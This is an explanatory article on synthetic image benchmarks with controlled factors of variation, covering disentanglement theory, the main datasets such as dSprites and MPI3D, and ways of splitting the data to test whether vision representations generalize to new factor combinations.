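# Testing whether image representations transfer: synthetic benchmarks with controlled factors of variation

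## What a controlled-factor benchmark is

A controlled-factor benchmark is a set of images whose maker chose every property that varies, such as an object's shape, colour or position, or the camera angle. Each of these properties is called a factor of variation, and the maker can set each one independently of the others. To test a vision model, researchers train it on some of the possible images, hold back others that differ from the training images in a known way, and measure how well the model predicts the factors in the held-back images. Most of these sets contain computer-rendered images, though a few consist of photographs of real objects on a motorised rig.

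### Hearts and squares

The smallest useful case has two factors with two values each, such as shape (heart or square) and colour (red or blue). An evaluator trains a model on red hearts, blue hearts and blue squares, giving it the correct colour and shape for each. The model sees red shapes and squares during training, but no red squares. The evaluator then shows it a red square and records its answers for colour and shape.

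If the task is to name the shape, shape is the target factor and colour is a nuisance factor, meaning one that changes the image but should not change the answer. If the task is to name the colour, the roles swap.

The difficulty is that every red object in the training set is a heart. If red hearts, blue hearts and blue squares are equally common, a model that guesses shape from colour alone gets two thirds of the pictures right (all the red ones and half of the blue ones), so it has to use the outline to do better. But two rules that use the outline fit the training pictures perfectly. One classes anything with a square outline as a square, and the other also requires it to be blue. The rules disagree only on the red square, which is not in the training set, so nothing in the training labels favours either rule. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the built-in preferences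 of a learning method among rules that fit the same data.

Position can play the same role as colour does here. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy set of 4,000 training images in which stars appear only in the top right and bottom left of the canvas, and moons only in the top left and bottom right. At test time both shapes can appear anywhere, so a classifier that has learned where stars tend to be instead of what they look like will make mistakes.

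Evaluators usually treat the model as two parts. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation. The readout, or probe, is a small model that predicts the factors from the representation. In some experiments, researchers train the encoder first, without labels, then freeze it and train only the readout. In others, they train one network from image to answer. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, treat everything before such a network's last linear layer as the encoder. They use only linear readouts because a powerful enough readout could memorise an answer for every image, and then any encoder that keeps the images distinct would look good.

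### Images as a function of their factors

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, give the set-up in a compact form. Each image is

x = g(y),

where y = (y₁, …, yₙ) lists the factor values and g is the rendering function, the fixed process that turns those values into pixels. For the hearts and squares, y is just (colour, shape). Training images come from one distribution over y and test images from another, and in their benchmark the two never overlap. The function g is the same in both. Test images that follow the training mix of factor values are in distribution, and images from a different mix are out of distribution.

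The model f has to recover y from x, so the ideal model is the inverse, f = g⁻¹. During training it sees only part of the range of y. It can learn to invert g on that part and still be wrong elsewhere, as happens with the rule "square outline and blue". A model that inverts g over the whole range passes the test, while one that relies on which values occurred together in training should fail, because the test breaks those pairings. The correlation between colour and shape comes entirely from the evaluator's choice of training images. The renderer can draw red squares as easily as blue ones, and red predicts "heart" only because the evaluator removed the red squares.

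With only two shapes, random guessing would get the red square's shape right half the time, so a pass means little until the grid of factor values is larger than two by two. Also, the inverse mapping from images to factors exists only if no two settings of the factors produce the same image, and rendered datasets do not always meet that condition. For example, a plain square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so no model can recover the angle from the image.

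### Why disentanglement was supposed to help

These benchmarks owe much of their popularity to a hypothesis about representations. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) listed general assumptions about the world that a learning system might exploit. One was that different factors generate the data, and that what a learner finds out about one factor mostly "generalizes in many configurations of the other factors". They proposed that a good representation should disentangle the factors that are mixed together in the image.

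Bengio and colleagues distinguished this aim from invariance. An invariant representation of shape discards colour, which is a problem if a later task needs it. Since designers often cannot tell in advance which factors later tasks will need, they recommended separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) adds that a new task should then depend on only a few elements of the representation, which a simple linear predictor could find quickly.

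Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a working definition in *β-VAE*. In a disentangled representation, single units respond to changes in single factors and are relatively unaffected by changes in the others. Their example is a simulator that can draw a small green apple, a small red one or a big green one. A simple classifier that relies on the units for shape should do just as well when size and colour change.

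We can calculate what the hypothesis predicts for the hearts and squares. Let c = 1 for red and −1 for blue, and s = 1 for a square and −1 for a heart. A disentangled encoder outputs (c, s). An entangled encoder might output (c, c × s), which is still different for each of the four pictures. A linear readout for shape, fitted to the three training pictures with targets of −1 for hearts and 1 for squares, has three unknowns (two weights and a constant), so there is exactly one solution for each encoder.

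| Picture | In training? | Disentangled (c, s) | Shape score | Entangled (c, c × s) | Shape score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red heart | yes | (1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Blue heart | yes | (−1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Blue square | yes | (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Red square | no | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | −3 |

On the disentangled representation, the fitted readout gives colour a weight of zero and classifies the red square correctly. On the entangled one, it fits the training pictures just as well but classifies the red square as a heart by a wide margin. The entangled representation contains all the information, but in a form that a linear readout cannot use.

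The example also shows that the hypothesis is stronger than a linear readout requires. If the pair (c, s) is rotated by 45 degrees, each number becomes a mixture of colour and shape, so single units no longer track single factors. A linear readout undoes the rotation and still classifies the red square correctly. The readout relies on linear factorisation, meaning that an image's representation is approximately a sum of one vector per factor value (one for red, one for square). Uselis and colleagues proved a result in the other direction for factors with two values each. If linear readouts, trained in the standard way on any of certain small subsets of the grid, classify every combination correctly and agree in their probabilities, then the representation must factorise linearly, with the directions for different factors at right angles. One such subset consists of a starting image plus,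 for each factor, one image that differs from it in that factor alone. With two factors, this could be a blue heart, a red heart and a blue square.

### The variational autoencoder and its β

The method that Higgins and colleagues proposed modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), a kind of neural network that learns from unlabelled images. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe the framework as a way to learn two models jointly: one that generates data from hidden variables and one that infers those variables from data. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every number in the representation. The network draws a random value from each of these bell curves, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from the values drawn. Training maximises

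E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where z is the list of drawn values. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the distance between the encoder's bell curves for this image, q(z|x), and one standard bell curve per number, p(z), which is the same for every image. If the encoder outputs the standard curve whatever the picture, the penalty is zero and the number carries no information, so the penalty works as a charge on information about the image. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A β-VAE sets β higher, which makes every bit dearer.

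Higgins and colleagues reasoned that under such pressure the most efficient code for independent factors would give each its own number. On a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify, from differences between representations, which factor the experimenter had held fixed. The β-VAE scored 99.2 percent and the ordinary VAE 61.6 percent. Principal component analysis, a much older linear method, reached 84.9 percent, so a high score on this measure does not by itself show that a method is very sophisticated. The pressure also makes reconstructions blurrier, and the representation can lose factors that change only a few pixels, which no readout can then recover.

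### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can, in general, find the factors from unlabeled data without further assumptions, although the β-VAE had seemed to do so.

The entangled encoder in the table shows why. Suppose a learner sees all four pictures equally often, without labels. Colour and shape then behave like two independent coin flips. So do colour and "match", the product c × s, which is 1 for red squares and blue hearts and −1 for the other two. A renderer with colour and match as inputs would produce the same four pictures with the same frequencies. A representation that separates colour from shape is entangled with respect to colour and match, and one that separates colour from match is entangled with respect to colour and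 shape. The image frequencies give the learner no basis for preferring colour and shape, even though people find that pair more natural.

Their theorem covers continuous factors and is stronger. Given two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to re-describe them so that every new factor depends on every old one while the distribution of images stays the same. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinitely many images, so more data does not help.

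The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so a method could still work on particular images that suit its inductive biases. Locatello and colleagues looked for such methods by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. An evaluator therefore has to measure each trained model rather than assume it is disentangled because it is a β-VAE.

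More recent work has looked for assumptions that make the factors recoverable. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that they can be recovered, up to their order and scale of measurement, under two main conditions and some technical ones. The first is that changing one factor must move the image, in the space of pixel values, at right angles to the change that any other factor makes. The second is that every combination of factor values must be possible. The paper illustrates the second condition with a ball on a rectangular field. Distance and direction from the centre locate the ball as well as two straight-line coordinates do, but the largest distances occur only towards the corners, so some combinations of distance and direction don't exist. Every combination of the straight-line coordinates does exist, so those are the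 factors recovered.

Their analysis also suggests that VAEs disentangle as well as they do because giving each number its own bell curve nudges the model towards the right-angle condition. When they replaced those curves in a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution and changed nothing else, a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on one set of rendered images and from 0.53 to 0.18 on another, although the original model's scores on the second set varied widely between runs. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) rely on a different assumption, roughly that the process generating the images does not distort distances much. Under this assumption, a plain autoencoder followed by a classical method for finding independent components disentangles several synthetic benchmarks.

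So "impossible" now means impossible without assumptions, and rendered images often come close to satisfying them. But taking the red squares out of training to test new pairings breaks the condition that every combination can occur, so the proof by Simon and colleagues does not cover an encoder trained on the remaining pictures. Schott and colleagues similarly note that earlier guarantees of this kind hold for the training distribution and may fail on another. Whether disentanglement helps with new pairings in practice has to be tested by experiment, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship as unclear.

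### Why the images are synthetic

Everything above assumes that someone knows y. The maker of a rendered image knows it because they specified it when generating the image. *KamonBench* (2026), a set of generated crests for testing models that handle both images and text, gets its container, modifier and motif labels this way, which avoids disagreement between human annotators.

Rendering also lets the evaluator change one factor and nothing else, which is hard to do with a camera. Bengio and colleagues point out that light, shape and material interact in an image, and that shadows can create what look like the edges of objects. If a model's output changes between two renderings that differ only in hue, the evaluator can attribute the change to hue, whereas a change between two photographs could have many causes.

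Finally, the benchmark contains every combination of its factor values. The shapes dataset made by Higgins and colleagues has 737,280 images, one for every combination of shape, size, rotation and position on its grid. An evaluator can therefore leave a pairing out of training and still have images of it for the test. In a collection of photographs, a pairing may be missing because it is rare or because it is impossible to photograph, like the pink cat on the moon that Uselis and colleagues mention.

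### The evaluator's tasks in order

The evaluator first chooses images whose factors suit the question, then decides whether to leave out of training a pairing of familiar values, values between familiar ones, or values beyond the familiar range. After training the encoder and the readout, the evaluator scores the predictions on the held-out images and, for comparison, on in-distribution images. The evaluator can then compare the scores of disentangled models with those of other models. Where a model fails, the evaluator finds out whether the encoder lost the factor or the readout predicted it wrongly, and whether more varied training images or a model pretrained on a large general image collection would change the result. Finally, the evaluator judges how far the score supports a claim about causes or about photographs.

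## Choosing the images and their factors

Several public image sets have fully known factors, so an evaluator can usually pick one instead of rendering a new set. The sets differ in which factors vary, how realistic the images look and what shortcuts a model can use.

### The main image sets

dSprites is the shapes dataset from the β-VAE experiments, and the plainest of the group. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, describe it as a unit test for disentanglement, borrowing the programmer's term for a small check of one function. Each image shows a single white shape on black, with no noise.

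Each Shapes3D image shows an object in a coloured room. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) lists six factors, including the hues of the floor, the wall and the object.

SmallNORB is an older dataset of photographs showing 50 toys from five categories (four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars), documented in Huang and LeCun's *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0* (2005). Two cameras photographed each toy from many elevations (angles above the horizontal) and azimuths (compass directions around the toy).

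Cars3D contains renderings of computer models of cars. MPI3D contains photographs of objects on a robot arm, plus two simulated copies of the same scenes. CelebGlow contains faces generated by a neural network. For the PUG family, Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) rendered photorealistic scenes in Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. One member, PUG: ImageNet, covers 151 of the categories in ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs.

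| Set | Factors, with number of values | Images | Pixels | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, size 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 | 64 × 64 | white shapes on black |
| Shapes3D | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, size 8, shape 4, viewing angle 15 | 480,000 | 64 × 64 | simple rendered room |
| SmallNORB | category 5, toy within category 10, elevation 9, azimuth 18, lighting 6 | 48,600 pairs | 96 × 96 | photographs of toys |
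| Cars3D | car type 183, azimuth 24, elevation 4 | 17,568 | 128 × 128 | rendered cars |
| MPI3D-toy | object colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two arm joints 40 each | 1,036,800 | 64 × 64 | simplified rendering |
| MPI3D-realistic | the same seven | 1,036,800 | 256 × 256 | near-photographic rendering |
| MPI3D-real | the same seven | 1,036,800 | 512 × 512 | photographs |
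| CelebGlow | smile 6, age 6, blondness 6, starting face 1,000 | 216,000 | 64 × 64 | generated faces |
| PUG: ImageNet | object model 724, environment 64, size 7, texture 9, camera orientation 18, object orientation 18, light 7 | 88,328 | high (about 330 kB a file) | photorealistic rendering |

Published descriptions of these datasets sometimes disagree, and multiplying the number of values for each factor is a quick way to catch mistakes. For Cars3D, galilai-group's *Source code for stable_datasets.images.cars3d* gives 183 car types, 24 azimuths and 4 elevations, which multiply to the correct total of 17,568 images. The paper that introduced MPI3D mentions 199 car models and 24 angles, which would make only 4,776 images, although its table has the right total. That table also lists SmallNORB as 128 × 128 pixels and not "real-world", but the images are photographs, and Huang and LeCun give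 their size as 96 × 96.

### How the number of images grows

dSprites has 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images, one for each combination. MPI3D has 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800. Every new factor multiplies the total by its number of values. Matthey and colleagues list colour as a sixth factor of dSprites, but its only value is white. With ten colours the set would have 7,372,800 images. Each pixel would also take three bytes instead of one, so the uncompressed files would grow from about 3 gigabytes to about 91.

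With physical objects, adding a factor also takes more labour. MPI3D needs 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 objects. If its three cameras fire together, the arm has to stop 345,600 times to cover the grid, which takes four days of continuous recording at one stop per second. A new factor with ten surface textures would raise these totals to 720 objects and 40 days.

The number of separate factor values grows far more slowly than the number of combinations. dSprites has 113 values (3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32), and replacing white with ten colours would add ten. This gap is the practical reason to care about new pairings. As Schott and colleagues argue, a model that relies on statistical patterns must be trained on most combinations, and their number rises exponentially with the number of factors. A model that has learned what each factor does to the image should need far fewer.

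PUG: ImageNet varies one factor at a time instead of combining them all. A full grid would have 724 × 64 × 7 × 9 × 18 × 18 × 7 images, about 6.6 billion. The released set has 122 images per object model, close to 123, the sum of the numbers of values for the other six factors. Each object appears in many environments and under many lights, but the two don't vary together, so an evaluator cannot test new pairings of them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested pairings in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* with another PUG dataset, which has 60 animals and 60 backgrounds.

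### Recording MPI3D

Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, wanted the same control over factors in photographs as in renderings. They built a stage around a robot arm with two joints, one turning about a vertical axis at the base and the other about a horizontal axis. Each joint moves through 180 degrees in 40 equal steps, and the arm moves to every combination of the two joints' positions.

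The arm carries a 3D-printed object at its tip, which is a cylinder, hexagonal prism, cube, sphere, pyramid or cone, in one of six colours, and roughly 65 or 45 millimetres across. (The paper's text mentions four shapes but lists six, and only six give the right total.) Three cameras at different heights provide the camera-height factor. A rotating table at the bottom sets the background colour to sea green, salmon or purple. Black sheets enclose the stage, and three light sources inside keep the illumination fairly even, so that daylight or a passing person does not add variation beyond the seven factors.

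Each of the six objects looks the same after certain rotations. But the objects' axes of symmetry never line up with the arm's joints as it moves, so each joint position still has a visible effect on the image.

For the realistic copy, Gondal and colleagues imported most of the scene from the design files they had used to build the stage and print the objects. They adjusted the cameras and surface shading by hand to match reference photographs, then rendered the images with a ray tracer, which simulates the paths of light. They point out small differences from the photographs, such as the shading on the object and a missing crack in the floor. The toy copy is deliberately simplified. All three versions share the same grid of factor values, so researchers can also use them to test transfer from simulation to photographs.

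### Which factor is the target

Because the labels cover every factor, an evaluator can make any factor the target. SmallNORB, however, was designed with category as the target and camera angle and lighting as nuisance factors. NYU describes the goal of the larger NORB collection, which has 194,400 images, as recognising objects purely from their shape, whatever the pose, lighting or surrounding clutter.

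Huang and LeCun also put five toys of each category in the training files and the other five in the test files. This suits their goal but makes it harder to test nuisance factors. If an evaluator keeps this split and also holds out one kind of lighting, a wrong answer may come from the new lighting or the new toy. To study lighting alone, the evaluator has to put the same toys in both the training and test files.

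The number of values each factor takes also matters. Object size in MPI3D has only two, so guessing is right half the time. When a factor has many values, neighbouring ones may be hard to tell apart. In dSprites, for example, Matthey and colleagues chose the smallest steps that would still change the pixels. To avoid this problem, Uselis and colleagues use a few widely spaced values, such as six of the 40 dSprites orientations.

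### Ordered and unordered values

Size and position are ordered factors, since a medium heart lies between a small one and a large one. Shape is categorical, and dSprites has nothing between a heart and a square. An evaluator can test values between or beyond the familiar ones only if the factor has an order. Schott and colleagues therefore never hold out a shape, and they also don't hold out values of two-valued factors.

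Their treatment of colour in MPI3D is harder to defend. They number the six colours from 0 to 5, then hold out colour 3 as an in-between value and colour 5 as a value beyond the range. But red, green, blue, white, olive and brown have no natural order, so a model that fails on the held-out colours has failed to handle unfamiliar colours rather than to continue a scale.

Hues in Shapes3D form a circle, so the last of the ten borders the first. Schott and colleagues hold out the last two as values beyond the training range. Their label numbers are outside that range, but on the colour wheel they lie between hues seen in training. The same applies to any angle that covers a full turn, such as orientation in dSprites, but not to the viewing angle in Shapes3D, which only runs from −30 to 30 degrees. An evaluator should check whether a factor is circular before treating it as ordered.

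### Background and hidden parts

dSprites has an empty background, so a model never has to find the object among other things. Gondal and colleagues describe two variants that fill it in. Noisy-dSprites has random noise behind the shape. Scream-dSprites has randomly tinted patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*, with the shape drawn by inverting the pixels it covers. Both keep the five factors of the original, so if the same test gives a lower score on the Scream version, the evaluator can attribute the fall to the background.

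Three-dimensional scenes add occlusion, where one part of the scene hides another. In MPI3D, a model sometimes has to infer the hidden part of an object from the visible part. Schott and colleagues suspect that such complications, more than the use of real photographs, make MPI3D harder for models than dSprites or Shapes3D. If occlusion completely hides the target factor, the evaluator should drop the image from the test because it doesn't contain the answer.

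### One image per combination or many

dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D contain exactly one image for each full combination of factor values. CelebGlow has 1,000 faces for each of its 216 combinations of smile, age and blondness.

An evaluator can also get many images per combination from a one-image grid by labelling fewer factors. Uselis and colleagues label two factors and let the others vary. In their example, each labelled factor has four values, and each value appears in two training pairings, which makes eight pairings. Each pairing appears in 8 positions and 12 rotations, so the training set has 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 images. The score on a held-out pairing is then an average over many images and depends less on any single awkward view. But the unlabelled factors become nuisance factors, so the evaluator has to vary them in the same way in every pairing to keep a model from using them to infer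 the labels.

### Symmetric shapes

Some orientations in dSprites are ambiguous because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. This lowers a model's orientation score for a reason unrelated to its representation.

Schott and colleagues measured the effect on dSprites by repeating their tests with angles from 0 up to, but not including, 90 degrees, which removes the ambiguity. They scored models with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When images were divided randomly into training and test sets, restricting the angles raised most models' scores from between about 0.70 and 0.95 to nearly 1. Symmetry had therefore lowered the in-distribution scores used for comparison, but it did not cause the failures on held-out pairings and values, where scores still dropped sharply with the restricted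 angles.

Looking for nearly identical images whose labels are far apart is a better check for this fault than looking for identical ones, which could miss most cases. Matthey and colleagues state that they made all the images different, while Schott and colleagues state that a square at 90 degrees is identical to one at 180. The spacing of the angles may explain the disagreement. If the 40 values run from 0 to 360 degrees with both ends included, each step is 360/39, or about 9.2 degrees, and a quarter turn falls between two steps. The best-matching squares are then 92.3 degrees apart, and the extra 2.3 degrees change only a few edge pixels in such a small image. (The first and last orientations would also coincide on that spacing, even for the heart.) The images are also probably at fault if a model's orientation errors cluster around multiples of 90 degrees for squares and 180 for ellipses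 but show no such pattern for hearts.

Uselis and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only the heart, which leaves 245,760 images but removes shape as a factor. To test shape as well, they made FunnySprites, a set with 14 abstract shapes in 14 colours. Each shape is asymmetric and connects 5 to 15 points on a 128 × 128 grid.

### Colours at fixed pixels

In Shapes3D the object always stands in the same part of the room, with the floor below and the wall behind. A model can get the floor's hue from one spot near the bottom of the image, without learning anything about floors. Schott and colleagues hypothesise that this is why models did fairly well with new pairings and in-between values on Shapes3D, but not on the other sets built from simple objects. In MPI3D, by contrast, a model has to find the tip of the arm to identify the object's colour.

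The explanation is plausible, but their experiment did not isolate it. Shapes3D also has mostly colour factors, unlike MPI3D, and Schott and colleagues suggest that a common building block of neural networks may happen to suit in-between colours.

An evaluator can check for the shortcut before training any encoder by fitting a small readout to the raw values of a few fixed pixels. If the readout predicts floor hue on the held-out images, a high score for floor hue is no evidence of a good representation. Another check is to shift each image by a random amount, in both training and test, and see whether the scores fall. This would not work in dSprites, where position is a factor and a shift would make the position label wrong.

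### Labels from a generative model

Schott and colleagues built CelebGlow to get more natural factors than the size and rotation of simple objects. They used Glow, a generative network that turns lists of numbers into images, in a version already trained on photographs of celebrities. This version came with directions in the space of those numbers labelled "Smiling", "Age" and "Blondness". For each of 1,000 random starting faces, they took six steps along each direction, in every combination, and shrank the resulting images from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels. They chose the step length by eye so that the faces would change clearly but stay plausible.

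A label in CelebGlow therefore records a number of steps rather than a measurement of, say, the smile itself. If the network's age direction also turns hair grey, changing the age label changes hair colour too, even though the grid treats age and blondness as independent. Two images can also share a smile label but look different, because step four from a face that was already grinning gives a different smile from step four from a solemn one. Schott and colleagues kept the random starting faces fairly similar, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

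An evaluator can find such faults by showing people two images that differ in one label and asking what changed. A separately trained classifier can run the same check on many more images. If its hair-colour score changes when only the age label does, the factors are mixed. Asking people to put the six steps of a smile in order also helps. If they can't, a model's errors on those steps are little evidence that its representation is poor.

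### Factors that change few pixels

Some factors alter the image much more than others, even when the labels are correct. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) call these factors "loud" in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*. They compared a dataset in which position was much louder than the other factors with one in which all factors were about equally loud. When position was loud, a VAE trained on pairs of images that differed in only a few factors learned the quieter factors much less well. A network trained directly on the factor labels was affected far less. The likely reason is the VAE's reconstruction term, which favours the factors that change the most pixels.

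Gondal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in MPI3D. Their best models separated camera height and background colour, the two factors that change the image most, but often confused pyramids with cones and olive with brown. A low score on shape may therefore reflect how little of the image the object fills.

The evaluator can measure in advance how much each factor changes the pixel values by varying one factor at a time and averaging the difference. Kazhdan and colleagues point out that the choice of colours affects the result. If colour changes the pixels less than the other factors do, an evaluator who makes new images can reduce the gap by picking more distinct colours.

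## Deciding what to leave out of training

After choosing the images, the evaluator decides which combinations of factor values to use for training and which to keep for the test. Two studies can use the same images and the same name for a test, yet their tests can differ greatly in difficulty because they leave different combinations out of training.

### Four ways to split a grid

Schott and colleagues split each image set in four ways. The table applies their rules to a small set of 25 images, one for each combination of five sizes and five positions. Each row is a size, and the five squares in a cell are the positions from left to right. Filled squares are training images and empty ones are test images. Every split has 9 training images and 16 test images.

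| Size | Random | Recombination | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ ■ □ □ ■ | ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ | ■ □ ■ □ ■ | ■ ■ ■ □ □ |
| 2 | ■ □ □ ■ □ | ■ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ | ■ ■ ■ □ □ |
| 3 | □ □ ■ □ □ | ■ □ □ □ □ | ■ □ ■ □ ■ | ■ ■ ■ □ □ |
| 4 | □ ■ □ ■ □ | ■ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ |
| 5 | ■ □ ■ □ □ | ■ □ □ □ □ | ■ □ ■ □ ■ | □ □ □ □ □ |

A random split, in which the evaluator picks the training images at random, gives almost no evidence about transfer because nearly every test image has a close neighbour in training. Schott and colleagues train on 32.6 percent of dSprites in their random split. A test image away from the edges of the grid has eight neighbours that differ from it by one step in size, rotation, horizontal position or vertical position. The chance that none of the eight is in training is 0.674⁸, or about 4 percent. A model can therefore do well by repeating,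 with little change, its answer for a training image that looks almost the same. The random split does show whether the model can learn the task at all, and it provides the in-distribution score for comparison.

A recombination test, which Schott and colleagues call composition, tests the model on combinations of factor values that were absent from training, although each value appeared there in other combinations. In the miniature set, the model trains on all five sizes at position 1 and all five positions at size 1, and is then tested on size 4 at position 3. If it fails, the way it estimates one factor probably depends on the value of the other.

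An interpolation test uses values between those seen in training. A model can pass by fitting a smooth curve through the training values, so passing shows little more than that its predictions change smoothly with the factor. An extrapolation test uses values outside the training range, where many curves that fit the training data equally well diverge. Passing this test is better evidence that the model has learned how the factor changes an image. Failure is harder to interpret, since the model may still predict the factor perfectly within the training range.

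For interpolation on dSprites, Schott and colleagues hold out two of the six sizes, eight of the 40 rotations and seven of the 32 positions along each axis, spread across each factor's range. For extrapolation, they hold out the same number of values from the top of each range, although rotation is circular, so its held-out values form one wide gap. Both splits leave 3 × 4 × 32 × 25 × 25 = 240,000 images for training. They keep the training share near 30 percent in every split, so a lower score on one split is unlikely to come from having fewer training images.

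Schott and colleagues put an image in their interpolation or extrapolation test set if at least one of its factors has a value left out of training. On dSprites, 314,400 of the 497,280 test images have exactly one such value, and the rest have two or more. An average over all of them mixes problems of different difficulty, so they also score the images with exactly one left-out value separately.

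### Leaving out one cell or a whole range

Recombination tests vary most in difficulty. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) distinguish two strengths in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. The weaker test, recombination-to-element, leaves out one narrow cell of the grid by restricting every factor at once. The stronger test, recombination-to-range, leaves out every image with a given pair of values, whatever its other factors. For both, they trained VAEs on the remaining images and tested how well the models reconstructed the missing ones.

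Their main whole-range test on dSprites leaves squares in the right half of the image out of training. This removes 122,880 images (1 shape × 6 sizes × 40 rotations × 16 horizontal positions × 32 vertical positions), or one sixth of the dataset. The training set still includes squares in the left half, and hearts and ellipses in the right half.

The narrow cell contains the smallest ellipses, in the bottom right corner, at rotations from 120 to 240 degrees. With about 14 rotations and 13 positions along each axis, it has roughly 2,400 images, or 0.3 percent of the dataset.

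A model can pass the narrow test without separating the factors. For each missing ellipse, the training set has one with the same position and rotation that is one size larger. It also has ellipses of the right size a few steps to the left, and hearts and squares in the same place. Blending the answers for these neighbours gives nearly the right result. The test is even easier because an ellipse looks the same after a half turn, so every missing ellipse has a near-copy in training at a rotation outside the excluded range.

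The missing squares have fewer close neighbours. The nearest training square with the same size, rotation and height is between 1 and 16 steps to the left, 8.5 on average. A heart or an ellipse may be in the same place, but copying its answer gives the wrong shape. Montero and colleagues found that all their models passed the narrow test on dSprites and failed the whole-range one. They take this as a sign that the models rely on overall similarity. To check this, an evaluator can plot the score against the distance to the nearest training square. If similarity explains the passes, the score should fall steadily with distance.

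But leaving out many images does not guarantee a hard test. Montero and colleagues also tried leaving out squares rotated by more than 90 degrees, which removes a quarter of dSprites. Because a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, the remaining images include near-copies of all the missing ones. They report very similar results for this variant, which is surprising because a model given the missing images as input has in effect been trained on them.

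### Choosing how many pairings the model sees

Montero and colleagues remove one block of pairings and keep the rest. Uselis and colleagues, in their 2025 study of data scaling, instead control how many pairings each value appears in. In their design, each of two factors can take n values, and each value appears in k training pairings. The evaluator trains on n × k pairings and tests on the other n × (n − k).

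With n = 4 and k = 2, there are 8 seen pairings and 8 unseen ones. One possible layout is:

| | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Shape 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | ■ | ■ | □ | □ |
| Blue | □ | ■ | ■ | □ |
| Green | □ | □ | ■ | ■ |
| Yellow | ■ | □ | □ | ■ |

Each pairing has 96 images (8 positions × 12 rotations), as in the earlier example. Training uses 768 images, which leaves another 768 for the test. The training set excludes the unseen pairings at every position and rotation, so this is a whole-range test in the sense of Montero and colleagues.

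The design lets an evaluator test the effect of the training images' variety separately from the effect of their number. Raising k from 2 to 3 increases the seen pairings from 8 to 12. If the evaluator also cuts the images per pairing from 96 to 64, the total stays at 768, and a higher score must come from the additional pairings. To test the effect of number, the evaluator can keep k at 2 and add images of the same pairings. At k = 1, each colour appears with only one shape, so the nuisance factor predicts the target perfectly.

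Comparing scores across different values of n needs more care. With k fixed at 2, raising n from 4 to 10 reduces the seen share from 50 to 20 percent and the score for random guessing from 25 to 10 percent.

The values of n and k also do not determine the layout. An evaluator could pair red and blue only with shapes 1 and 2, and green and yellow only with shapes 3 and 4. This layout still has n = 4 and k = 2, but the colour always shows which half of the shapes to choose from. A model can learn to infer the half from the colour, and that inference would be wrong for all eight unseen pairings. In the layout shown above, the sets of shapes overlap from one colour to the next, so the shapes do not divide into halves by colour. Anyone repeating the experiment therefore needs the list of pairings as well as n and k.

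### Why two studies can seem to disagree

The share of images used for training differs greatly between published recombination tests. Schott and colleagues train on 26 to 32 percent of the images, depending on the set. Montero and colleagues train on 83 percent when they leave out the squares on the right, 87.5 percent in their whole-range test with Shapes3D, and more than 99 percent in the narrow tests.

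That difference alone can reverse the apparent result. A model could be right about every test image one step away from a training image in the miniature set and wrong about all the others. In the recombination split shown earlier, 7 of the 16 test images are one step from a training image, so the model scores 44 percent. If the evaluator instead holds out only the two largest sizes at the two rightmost positions, 84 percent of the images remain for training, and three of the four test images are one step from a training image. The same model then scores 75 percent. An evaluator using the first split would conclude that the model mostly fails at recombination, while one using the second would conclude that it mostly succeeds.

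*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) tests real models with two procedures, one that excludes 40 percent of the images from training (about 60 percent elsewhere in the paper) and one that excludes 10 percent. Out-of-distribution accuracy was 11.6 percent lower on average with the larger exclusion, although in-distribution accuracy was similar. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the share of images excluded, because the larger exclusion also makes more factors new at the same time.

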